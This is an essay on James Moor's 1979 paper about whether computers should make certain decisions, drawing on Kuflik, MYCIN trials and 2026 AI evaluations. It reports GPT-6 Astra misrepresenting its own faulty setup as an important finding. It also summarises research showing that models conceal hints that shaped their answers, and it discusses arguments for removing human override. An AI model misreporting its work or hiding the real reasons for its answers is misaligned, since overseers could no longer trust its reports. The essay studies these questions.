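# James Moor's "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?" (1979)

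## What Moor asked in 1979, and whether computers make decisions at all

James H. Moor (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who taught at Dartmouth College from 1972 and helped found computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that computing raises. He is best known for his 1985 paper "What Is Computer Ethics?", which became a classic, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing*.

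Six years earlier, in the thirteen-page paper *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) had asked the narrower question of whether people should keep some decisions from computers however good the machines become. People already used computers to calculate and to consult. Moor was concerned with the possibility that computers would become "full-fledged decision makers" on matters of human welfare, as perhaps to a limited extent they already had. He expected some readers to find this exhilarating and others to find it repugnant. He hoped to avoid both attitudes, which he called computerphilia and computerphobia, by treating as much of the question as he could as a matter for evidence. He concluded that the only general ban that holds up is on computers deciding what our basic goals and values are.

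Moor was writing about the computers of the 1970s, which could play games, prove theorems, recognize patterns and handle some natural language. A program called DENDRAL could match the best chemists at working out the structure of certain families of molecules from laboratory data, but in most other areas of chemistry it performed like a novice or worse. Another program, MYCIN, advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. Moor says that no computer came close to the general intelligence of an average person.

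### Two senses of "decision"

Before asking which decisions computers should never make, Moor has to address the objection that computers may not be the kind of thing that makes decisions at all.

Moor first separates two senses of "making a decision." In the narrow sense, it means arriving at a course of action by any means, as someone does when picking any card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it includes the process of finding out the options, weighing them, and choosing on that basis, as a person does when thinking over a move in checkers.

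People can use a computer to make decisions in the narrow sense, much as they can flip a coin. The objection is that a computer cannot decide in the broad sense, because it cannot investigate and evaluate alternatives.

Moor suspects that the objection seems plausible because people picture the computer as a machine for doing arithmetic. He observes in a note that even arithmetic requires some interpretation on our part. Physically, the computer is only a system changing its state, and we have to read those changes as symbols before they count as addition. Once we allow that reading, it is hard to see why we should refuse all others. A programmer may also say that the computer "decides" whether one string of characters matches another, but Moor concedes that a skeptic could dismiss this as jargon. He needs an example that actually involves weighing options, and he takes one from checkers.

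### How Samuel's program chose a move

Moor's example is a checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM developed in the 1950s. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, too many to compute, and nobody knew a method that guaranteed even a draw. So the program had to evaluate positions without calculating how the game would end.

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), describes how it did this. The program first listed its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, usually at least three moves deep. It went deeper where a capture was pending and stopped at twenty moves whatever the situation. It then gave each of the resulting positions a score:

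score = P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Here P is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each f is another measurable feature of the board, such as control of the center or the number of squares a side could move to, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts.

The program worked backward from the scores it found, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. It could not simply aim for the highest score, since reaching it might require the opponent's cooperation. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the score at +8 or −2, and a second allows replies that leave it at +3 or +1. The program would value the first move at −2 and the second at +1, so it would play the second.

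The weights changed with experience. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha revised its weights during play. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the features that had counted in the earlier position's favor had probably carried too little weight, and Alpha adjusted the weights accordingly. When Alpha won, Beta took over its scoring. After Alpha had lost several games, usually three, the program cut Alpha's largest weight to zero, a deliberately drastic change to get it unstuck. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied. A feature that repeatedly proved the least useful went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place. Samuel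 found that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

Moor considers this a paradigm of decision making. The computer analyzes the situation, discovers the available moves, evaluates them and selects one. He thinks this counts as deciding even though the computer evaluates moves with a polynomial, because a person could use the same polynomial to choose moves, though far more slowly.

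That much seems right. But Moor adds that the program improved until it beat a human checkers champion, and later accounts cast doubt on this. The win was a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, whom IBM advertised as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and his tournament results never justified calling him a master. IBM itself now describes him as a "self-described" master in *The games that helped AI evolve*. Schaeffer later analyzed the game with Chinook, a much stronger program, and found that the position was a draw until Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row. Samuel's program then made a mistake that would have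 let Nealey draw, but he missed it. The following year, Nealey won one game and drew five in a six-game rematch played by postcard.

The program did worse against real champions. Schaeffer and Lake report in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996) that in 1965 it played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. Samuel, however, writes in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that Hellman won all four games by mail but drew a hurried game across the board. He also says there that the program still could not outplay masters. Even so, a writer in the magazine *Omni* claimed in 1979, the year of Moor's paper, that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years before. In fact, no program won the world title until Chinook did in 1994, and the University of Alberta did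 not announce until 2007 that its researchers had solved the game.

This doesn't affect the first step of Moor's argument, because a weak player who surveys the board and weighs the options is still deciding, just not very well. Moor is also somewhat cautious about the win. Later in the paper he calls it impressive but says that a computer would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents before anyone could call it competent. By 1979 Samuel's program had at least the beginnings of such a record, and its results were poor.

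### Consciousness, and who is really deciding

An objector might say that weighing options counts as deciding only if it is done consciously. Moor, who wrote his doctoral thesis on computer consciousness, answers this in a single paragraph. He says that we are conscious of much of our decision making, but that we also choose food and clothes with no idea why, and companies spend a great deal on market research into the influences we fail to notice. Sometimes we are unaware that we are deciding at all, as when a driver in heavy traffic makes a string of complex decisions while thinking about something else. Since our awareness of our own decisions ranges from full to none, Moor concludes that awareness is not essential to deciding.

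The examples prove a little less than he wants. They all involve creatures who are conscious most of the time and could turn their attention to the road if something went wrong, so someone who thinks only a conscious *being* can decide anything could accept them all. The examples do rule out the simpler claim that each decision has to be a conscious event. The objector then has to explain what consciousness contributes, given that so much weighing of options evidently goes on without it.

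Another objection grants that computers do something complicated but insists that the people who use them make the decisions. Moor replies that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Having the power means being in the right position and holding the authority. Only one person at a time has the power to make the decisions of a United States president, although many people may have the ability. The president's power comes from an election under the Constitution, so in a sense the voters use the president to make decisions, but nobody concludes from this that the president does not decide. Similarly, people can delegate the power to decide to a computer, and the computer can be a decision maker even though they use it for this purpose.

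Moor rightly claims only that being used by someone is compatible with making decisions. We also use coins to settle things, and a coin doesn't weigh options. The fact that someone uses a thing therefore doesn't show whether it decides in the broad sense. The case that it does has to rest on the process, as it does with Samuel's program.

### Leaving persons out, and why the word matters

By "computers" Moor means the electronic and mechanical devices that people ordinarily call computers. He excludes the idea that human beings are a kind of computer, as well as computers that might count as persons. He explains in a note that he expects interesting results about computer decisions without raising matters of civil rights. If a machine were a person, we would have to ask what we owed it and whether we could justify denying it a say. So he stipulates that his computers may be very good at particular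 kinds of decision, but that none has enough variety of decision-making abilities, "among other things", to be a person.

This is a reasonable way to keep the paper short, and Moor relies on it later when he discusses responsibility. But it limits the "never" in his title to machines that are not persons, and he offers no test for telling when a machine has a wide enough range of abilities to count as one.

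Moor thinks we should describe some computer activity as decision making because the description is true and because avoiding it leads us to underestimate what computers could do to society. "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control," he writes, and his ultimate question is which parts of our lives, if any, computers should control.

The point about control holds even for decisions in the narrow sense. If a town agreed to settle its budget by flipping a coin, the coin would control the budget. With a decision in the broad sense, we can also ask whether the process of weighing options is a good one, which we can't ask about a coin flip. The word "decision" can also mislead by letting people present their own choices as the machine's, which Moor warns about later in the paper.

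### Do computers only carry out our decisions?

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik raised a difficulty that Moor's two replies do not fully answer. Kuflik argues that a computer making a decision is also carrying out decisions people made earlier about which factors to consider and which problem-solving strategies to follow (p. 174). He calls the computer's decisions "secondary or subordinate" and the human ones more fundamental, and concludes that the people who design and program computers must bear the ultimate moral responsibility for what follows.

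The dispute predates both philosophers' contributions and began with this same checkers program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed to learning machines that could beat their own programmers at checkers. He held that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers and show originality even in how they weight their strategy. Samuel disagreed in print a few months later, writing that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He still held this view in 1964, when he told *Fortune* that machines would one day modify their own rules, and even the way they modify them, but only after people had shown them how to proceed (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*).

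Moor more or less took Wiener's side. According to the fourth note in Kuflik's paper (p. 182), Moor replied to him that programmed computers can evolve beyond their original programs, so the decisions people originally made may not be very relevant. Kuflik answers that if people programmed the computer to be able to evolve, or programmed the computer that programmed it, then "in some sense" they still bear the ultimate responsibility for what follows.

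Samuel's program supports each of them in part. In an early test of 28 games it discarded and replaced 29 features, and nobody at IBM chose the weights it ended up with. So the program partly determined which factors to take into account, one of the things Kuflik assigns to people. But it could only draw on the list it had. Samuel tried to find a way for the program to invent features of its own and failed, and in 1967 he wrote that the list "still remains a man-generated list", subject to all the failings of the people who drew it up. Samuel also chose to have the program look ahead and assume that the opponent would make the moves that were worst for it.

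Even if we grant everything Kuflik claims, it does not follow that computers do not decide. A loan officer who applies a bank's lending policy is carrying out a more basic decision by the directors, but she still decides who gets the loan. Kuflik seems to see this, since he adds the proviso "if they are making decisions at all" and elsewhere sets that question aside as incidental to his own. He also changes the subject slightly in answering Moor. Moor had said that we might no longer learn much about what the computer decides from the original human decisions, and Kuflik responds with a claim about who must answer for what it decides, so both could be right. Moor denies that computers of the kind he is discussing are morally responsible for anything, so he and Kuflik have little to disagree about on that point.

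Kuflik's objection has real force when applied to the program's overall aim. Samuel set the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand and did not let the program change it. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Its learning would then only make it better at that game.

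## How Moor would test a computer's competence

Having argued that computers can make decisions, Moor asks how well they can make them. One logical limit is the halting problem. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, we could write a second program, D, that takes any program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. D would then run forever if H predicts stopping, and stop if H predicts running forever. Given its own code, D would do the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist.

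Moor accepts the result but thinks it doesn't help us choose which decisions to delegate. He wants to know how computers compare with people, and people seem to have the same limitation. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if there is one, so a person who could always tell whether programs stop could settle every conjecture of that kind, and nobody can. Moor adds that if we seriously set out to judge whether complicated programs would stop, computers would probably do better than we would.

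He then claims that a computer's competence at a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter, and that people can gather evidence to determine it. His third claim is that, for most intellectual activities, nobody yet knew whether computers would one day match or exceed human ability. This claim describes the state of knowledge in 1979, so it can go out of date without undermining the other two.

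### The optimists and the pessimists

Moor calls his position "nothing more than common sense", but people on both sides thought the evidence had already settled the question. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create". They expected such machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in "the visible future". Writing 21 years later, Moor found some of the field's achievements amazing but saw no strong evidence for that forecast.

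The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus erred in the other direction, concluding in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was extremely unlikely. He based this partly on the field's failures, which doesn't impress Moor, since anyone could have said the same of any science in its early years. Dreyfus's more interesting argument came from phenomenology, the close description of lived experience. He observed that we usually take in a whole situation at once and pick out what matters, without an analysis we could write down as rules. He inferred that all intelligent behavior involves capacities that nobody can program.

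Moor thinks the observation is correct and illustrates it with a pun: "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had." We grasp several meanings at once and know which one belongs in a discussion of Dreyfus. We aren't aware of any long analysis, but that doesn't mean no analysis took place. Behavior that looks capricious at one level may follow laws at another, and a computer may be able to carry out the processes we don't notice. Moor had already argued that deciding doesn't require consciousness, because we are unaware of much of our own thinking. Here he uses the same fact to show that we can't find out by introspection what is programmable.

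Dreyfus's forecast was wrong, since a great deal of further progress followed. But much of it came from systems that learn from examples, and he was mainly criticizing programs built from explicit rules.

Moor uses the chemistry program DENDRAL to discuss choosing a good scientific hypothesis, another task that might seem impossible to program. DENDRAL worked from the output of a mass spectrometer, a machine that breaks a sample into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Its success with a few families of molecules is a good reason to distrust claims that computers could never do this task. But it performed at a novice's level in most of chemistry, so its narrow success doesn't show general ability.

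Charles Ess, a philosopher who works on information ethics, took a position close to Dreyfus's in a 2025 tribute to Moor. Ess is concerned with *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, by which he means the capacity to make judgments that fit their context and to correct them along the way. He believes that present technologies cannot fully reproduce it, and he reports that the relevant AI researchers broadly agree. But he concedes that Moor is still right that the question is ultimately empirical. This makes his view a claim about current machines and a prediction about later ones, both of which people can test.

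### Records, reasons and the case of MYCIN

Moor defines competence as the ability to perform at a given level, so the main evidence for it is performance. For decisions, this means the decision maker's record of right and wrong decisions and the justifications it offers. How much each counts depends on how clear the standards are.

When standards are clear, we can class every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on a horse race. It hardly matters that a bettor who routinely picks winners can't explain how he does it, and explanations are "small consolation" if he can't pick winners. In such cases, justifications become important only when the track record is missing or we have reason not to trust it.

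When standards are fuzzy, some decisions, such as choosing a career, are hard to class as correct or incorrect. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but we can examine the professor's reasons for each one. The fuzzier the standards, the harder it is to establish a clear record and the more we have to rely on the reasons. Moor presents clear and fuzzy standards as two extremes and places many decisions between them.

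Moor's main example of a computer deciding under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Physicians often have to prescribe before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and many of them don't specialize in infections. MYCIN asked about the patient and the test results so far, then reported which organisms were likely. Before recommending drugs, it also asked about matters such as allergies, kidney and liver function, and the site of the infection. It worked from more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw or an action to take when certain conditions held. It could use the same rules to tell a physician why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion.

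Moor values MYCIN's explanations because they let the physician check the program's competence without knowing its overall record. MYCIN's designers also wanted users to accept the program. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain itself. These purposes can conflict, because a fluent explanation may also lead users to accept bad advice.

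Moor cites a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN in which experts found 75% of its therapy recommendations acceptable. This figure is hard to interpret on its own. In one early trial, five infectious-disease faculty members and fellows at Stanford, where MYCIN was developed, reviewed its advice on 15 cases, knowing that it came from a computer. The approval rate also doesn't show how often they would have accepted a colleague's advice.

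A better trial appeared in September 1979, too late for Moor to discuss. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, took ten cases of meningitis and compared MYCIN's choice of drugs in each with the choices of nine human prescribers. Eight independent specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing which were the computer's. They rated MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time. A lecture slide, the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, lists scores of 40 to 60 for five members of the Stanford medical faculty, 60 for a postdoctoral fellow, 45 for a resident and 30 for a student. (The slide gives the maximum as 80, but its 65 for MYCIN matches the published percentage, so the other scores are presumably percentages too.)

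The program's 65% approval rate would look poor without the comparison to the Stanford specialists, who did no better. The result also strongly supports Moor's claim that people can gather evidence about competence even when experts disagree about what is correct. But it complicates his view that fuzzy standards make justifications more important. The evaluators compared choices of drugs without seeing the program's explanations, which would have revealed which choices were its own. Their blind ratings produced a usable record where Moor thought a clear one was impossible. That record is only as reliable as the panel and covers just ten cases of a single disease, but most medical programs had less. In a later account of the trial, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues remark that independent experts had evaluated few such systems.

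### Looking inside the program

People can also examine how a program works. Moor thinks this isn't essential in principle, because we can infer that a computer is competent if it performs well enough, just as we do with people whose brains we have never examined. In practice, he thinks examining the program can help a lot, particularly when a decision needs a justification and the computer can't supply one. He also admits that a program that generally performs well may still have hidden bugs.

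Moor gives that admission too little weight. A good record supports predictions about cases like those it covers. With other people, we can often predict beyond those cases, because they are built much as we are and we know roughly how a tired driver or a careless doctor goes wrong. But a program with an excellent record may fail in a way no person would, on an input nobody thought to try.

Moor sees little point in asking whether a computer decides on the same basis as a person, since the answer depends on how that basis is described. Samuel's checkers program looked ahead as people do, but it scored positions with a polynomial, which human players don't use. If a computer ever exceeds human competence, Moor thinks it will very likely decide on a different basis from ours.

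Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought this difference was a reason to keep computers out of some work altogether. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be "correct". But computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He said computers are outsiders to human affairs, much as a person can be an outsider to another culture.

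Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. An informed outsider can decide well, as when a visiting physician makes better medical decisions than anyone in the community could. Similarly, a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches one. Moor also notes that the "bases" of a computer's decisions could mean either its internal operation or the justifications it gives, and that Weizenbaum hasn't shown that either must be unacceptable. Moor doesn't predict that a computer will one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, but he argues that nobody has ruled it out.

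The reply works against the claim that a computer's bases must *always* be bad ones, but it is less effective against Weizenbaum's main point that computers *ought not* to be given such tasks. He has already allowed that they may get the answer right, so better evidence of competence would not change his mind. Someone might think, for instance, that a defendant is owed judgment by a person who could have been on trial in the same way. That is a question of values, which Moor treats separately from competence.

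### Two questions to ask about any computer

Moor is equally critical of people who trust computers too readily. He argues that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. In every case, he proposes asking what the nature of the computer's alleged competence is and how it has been demonstrated.

Moor imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority. Asking the first question is enough to show that the announcement is misleading. The computer may be flawless at sorting employees by seniority, but it did not decide that the company should cut a fifth of its staff or that seniority should determine who goes.

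Moor's other example is nuclear war. Computers already made part of the decision about whether to launch missiles, and Moor worries that their immediate users and the public might believe the computers have a competence they lack. The second question is the difficult one here. A launch system can build up a record in drills and false alarms, but nobody can test it against a series of real attacks. By Moor's account, people would then have to rely more on the reasons the system gives, and they might have only minutes to consider them.

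### A record in forecasting

Forecasting in 2026 is close to Moor's horse race. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI systems and people estimate the chances of future events, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. Every question eventually has a known answer, but a single forecast is rarely just right or wrong, since someone who gave an event a 70% chance may have judged well even if it didn't happen. Forecasters therefore score higher the more probability they gave to what happened, and over many questions the better forecaster should have the higher score. Moor allows for this kind of test when he writes of judging a series of decisions.

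Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar result from another contest in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

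This is the sort of evidence Moor wanted, and it is good enough that we hardly need the bots' reasons. But his first question still matters, because the result comes from a selected team. All 274 bots together finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Anyone who relied on the 2025 record would have badly underestimated the bots of 2026, which supports Moor's remark that we have to determine what computers can do competently "at particular times".

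### Work without an answer key

Office work has less precise standards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Epoch judged the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% meant that it would be fine to automate the task.

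Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. Newer models also fell short in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

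A checklist makes fuzzy standards more manageable by replacing one vague question with many narrower ones. It can also mislead, since a model may earn most of its points on the easy items, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have believed it, but anyone who checked the reasoning would have found the mistake, which supports Moor's advice to examine justifications. GPT-6 Astra also failed at the self-correction that Ess considers essential to practical judgment, although one failure can't show that no computer could do better.

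Epoch's results do not show that AI is incompetent at office work in general. The group dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. We also can't read the 65% score as a comparison with people. MYCIN also scored 65%, and comparison with doctors' scores showed that this was a good result. A checklist score needs the same kind of human baseline.

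### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

MYCIN explained its advice using the same rules that had produced it. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe what led to the decision. So the model's internal operation and its stated justification, the two meanings of "bases" that Moor found in Weizenbaum, may not match.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple case of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

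The mismatch is more worrying when the hidden influence is a bad reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models are from early 2025, and the rates may be different for later ones.

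An explanation that leaves out the real cause of a decision can still be useful. A sound legal argument can show that a ruling is defensible, regardless of how the computer produced the argument, but it is much weaker evidence of how the computer will rule next. If a model's answer depended on a professor's opinion, the answer may change when the opinion does, whatever reasons the model gave. Moor recognized that people have this problem too, and mentioned the hidden influences on what we buy.

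When standards are fuzzy, then, testers should do more than read the computer's justifications. They can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a loan application, and see whether the decision changes. Chen and colleagues did this without access to the models' internal workings. Moor can therefore keep his view that inspecting those workings isn't essential in principle, provided that people test performance much more deliberately than by asking the computer for its reasons.

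## Three rules Moor rejected, and the one he kept

Even when a computer has proved good at making some kind of decision, Moor thinks we still have to ask whether we should let it. He considers three possible general bans, which he calls "dubious maxims". He finds each one plausible but describes a situation in which following it would do more harm than good.

One maxim Moor rejects is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. We enjoy making many of the decisions that affect our lives, and we value the freedom to make them. A computer might be perfectly competent to tell someone which shoe to put on first, but Moor says such a meaningless intrusion would greatly reduce that person's quality of life. As a counterexample to the maxim, he argues that people might like to make certain medical decisions themselves, but there would be a powerful moral argument for letting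 a computer decide if its diagnoses and treatments would save many lives and prevent much suffering.

Moor doesn't say who wants to make these decisions. If doctors do, the example is convincing, because a doctor's enjoyment of diagnosis matters much less than patients' lives. It is less convincing if a patient wants to choose her own treatment. Many people think a competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and she doesn't obviously lose this right when a computer becomes the best judge of whether she needs one.

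Moor also rejects the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. He agrees that we don't want a less competent computer making life-or-death medical decisions. But some factory work and long space voyages may be so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to spare people the work and accept somewhat worse decisions. Kuflik makes a similar point about tedious work, but only where mistakes would not seriously affect anyone's life or health. Moor needs a condition like this because the people spared the work may not be the ones who suffer from the mistakes. For example, having a mediocre computer inspect car brakes would relieve the inspectors' boredom but put drivers in more danger.

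The last maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override, meaning reverse in a particular case. Moor considers this the most reasonable of the three, especially given the science fiction in which computers take control and enslave us. As a counterexample, he imagines that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people and injure hundreds of thousands, that computers drive far more safely, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override them. He says there would then be a persuasive argument for making an override impossible, at least in practice.

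Moor replaces the maxims with an instrumental view. In each situation, he argues, we should find out whether letting a computer decide would serve our goals and values better than the alternative. The pleasure of choosing, the competence of each party and the chance to step in all still count, but none is decisive by itself. His examples are hypothetical, so they show only that exceptions to the maxims are possible. The maxims could still be good rules of thumb.

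### When people may overrule the computer

Letting people correct a computer could make things worse, because they may overturn good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a computer makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 of them wrong. Each correct decision that someone overturns becomes a new error, so if people overturn more than 10 correct decisions, there will be more errors than before, even if they also fix the original 10.

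| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Free override | 8 | 20 | 10 − 8 + 20 = 22 |
| Override only at gross failures | 3 | 1 | 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 |

The people with the free override catch 80% of the computer's errors and overturn only about 2% of its correct decisions. But the computer makes 99 correct decisions for every error, so they still overturn more correct decisions than they catch errors. If the same people supervised a computer that made 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, they would catch 40 and overturn about 19 correct decisions, leaving 29 errors instead of 50. At these rates, a free override helps only if the computer makes more than about 25 errors in 1,000 decisions, so people should become more reluctant to intervene as the computer improves.

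Kuflik's reply to Moor depends on the last row of the table. He grants that a computer may be more reliable than people overall, but points out that it may be less reliable in certain situations that people can easily recognize. A pilot shouldn't override a normal flight path because he is bored or thinks he could save 5% on fuel. But if the computer is flying the plane into the side of a mountain, it would be foolish for him to trust its record. Kuflik therefore recommends a limited override, which trained people may use only in clearly defined emergencies. He suggests that two or more crew members might have to agree before using it, in case a pilot is imagining things.

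A simple count of errors also understates the value of this arrangement, since gross failures are often the deadly ones. Kuflik describes a 66-year-old patient in Texas who received a fatal overdose from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. An operator had corrected a mistaken command, and a software fault then caused the machine to deliver far more radiation than intended. When the patient cried out, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik argues that the staff should have been ready to believe the patient and shut the machine down.

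Kuflik acknowledges in a note that, under limited override, people who have nothing to do except wait for a rare emergency may stop paying attention and respond badly when it comes. He suggests giving them other active tasks, such as questioning the computer and collecting data on the state of the machine. A designer therefore can't simply choose the last row of the table, because whether people catch three errors and overturn only one correct decision depends on their training and on what they do for the rest of the day.

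Kuflik accepts that in rare cases even a limited override might be a mistake. But he thinks people must never give up background oversight, the duty to review a computer's performance from time to time and withdraw its authority if necessary. He compares this to trusting a doctor, whose expertise we can reasonably defer to without checking every prescription, though we should stop if she turns up drunk or prescribes something bizarre. He argues that anyone who knows enough to hand over a decision responsibly should also know enough to notice that the arrangement is failing.

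This is compatible with Moor's rejection of the third maxim. For example, a passenger might have no way to take control of a driverless car, but a public authority could still study the accident figures and order the cars off the road. Kuflik doubts that he and Moor really disagree. One of his two reasons is that Moor says people have a continuing responsibility to ask about a computer's competence and the values it serves, which Kuflik considers equivalent to background oversight. That seems fair, since there would be little point in asking if nobody could act on the answer.

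Kuflik's other reason is Moor's worry about computers dehumanizing our lives. Kuflik takes this to mean that some activities have a value that they lose when a machine takes over. But Moor says the worry should be about responsibility, and he thinks computers could one day make some of the most humane decisions. Moor's shoe example would have supported Kuflik better, because the computer in it chooses competently and still makes someone's life worse.

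### What a good outcome can leave out

Kuflik offers two examples of his own to show that results aren't all that matters. He imagines a system called Gift-Perfect that works out what would please each person you love, orders it and pays from your account. You only have to type "birthday gift for Mom". She might like the present, but Kuflik thinks that giving it this way would miss much of the point, which is partly to show that you have thought about her. His other example is a computer that solves crosswords faster and more accurately than you can. Nobody would hand over the daily crossword for that reason, because the point is to solve it yourself.

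Moor can accept both examples. If your goal is to solve the puzzle yourself, a computer that fills in the grid hasn't served that goal, however good its answers. But this makes the instrumental view harder to apply. Once doing something yourself has its own value, someone has to weigh that value against better results, and evidence about the computer's competence won't show how much it is worth.

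Moor also evaluates one situation at a time, which could hide a loss that builds up over many of them. The philosopher James Lenman describes such a loss in his 2001 essay *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, which Weckert (2007) reprints in *Computer Ethics* with Moor's and Kuflik's papers. In Lenman's story, machines take over music, then science, conversation and sex, until people no longer bother to leave home or have children. In the year 3000, visiting aliens find the machines still composing symphonies with nobody to hear them. Lenman admits the story is unlikely, but he uses it to argue that people need to be of use to themselves and one another, and that technology can be too successful at freeing them from that. Each change might have passed Moor's test if people had considered it separately.

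A more recent objection, from Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is that handing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity even when the AI decides correctly. She is thinking of people who already have duties to one another, such as a judge to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. A person facing life in prison is entitled to what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect due to someone simply as a human moral agent. Susienka argues that this requires a person who understands what the sentence will do to that particular life and takes responsibility for imposing it, which a computer can't do even if it produces the same sentence.

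She also thinks delegation harms the people who delegate, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. A human override doesn't reassure her, because people have psychological and institutional reasons to go along with the computer and may end up mainly taking the blame for its mistakes.

Susienka's argument improves on Weizenbaum's claim that computers would always judge on unacceptable bases, because it doesn't need to show that the computer's reasons are bad. The argument is stronger for judges than for doctors. A criminal sentence is partly a community's way of holding someone to account, so it matters who delivers it. A patient with meningitis mostly needs the right drug, and a doctor can sit with her, explain the treatment and take responsibility for it even if a computer chose it. Susienka objects that a statistical prediction treats the patient as a type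 rather than an individual, but a doctor who prescribes before the laboratory results arrive also relies on how similar patients have fared.

Susienka leaves room for exceptions. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which ones. She also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. Moor could agree with most of this by counting the loss of recognition as one of the drawbacks of delegating, though they would probably still disagree about how serious that loss is.

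### The decision Moor reserves for people

The one rule Moor keeps is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding. These are the ultimate norms by which we judge everything else, so by definition we have no further values by which to judge them. He concludes that since we want computers to work for our ends, we obviously want to stop them from changing those ends. A computer might otherwise decide to promote the welfare of computers at our expense, or to treat inconsistency as a sign of good reasoning.

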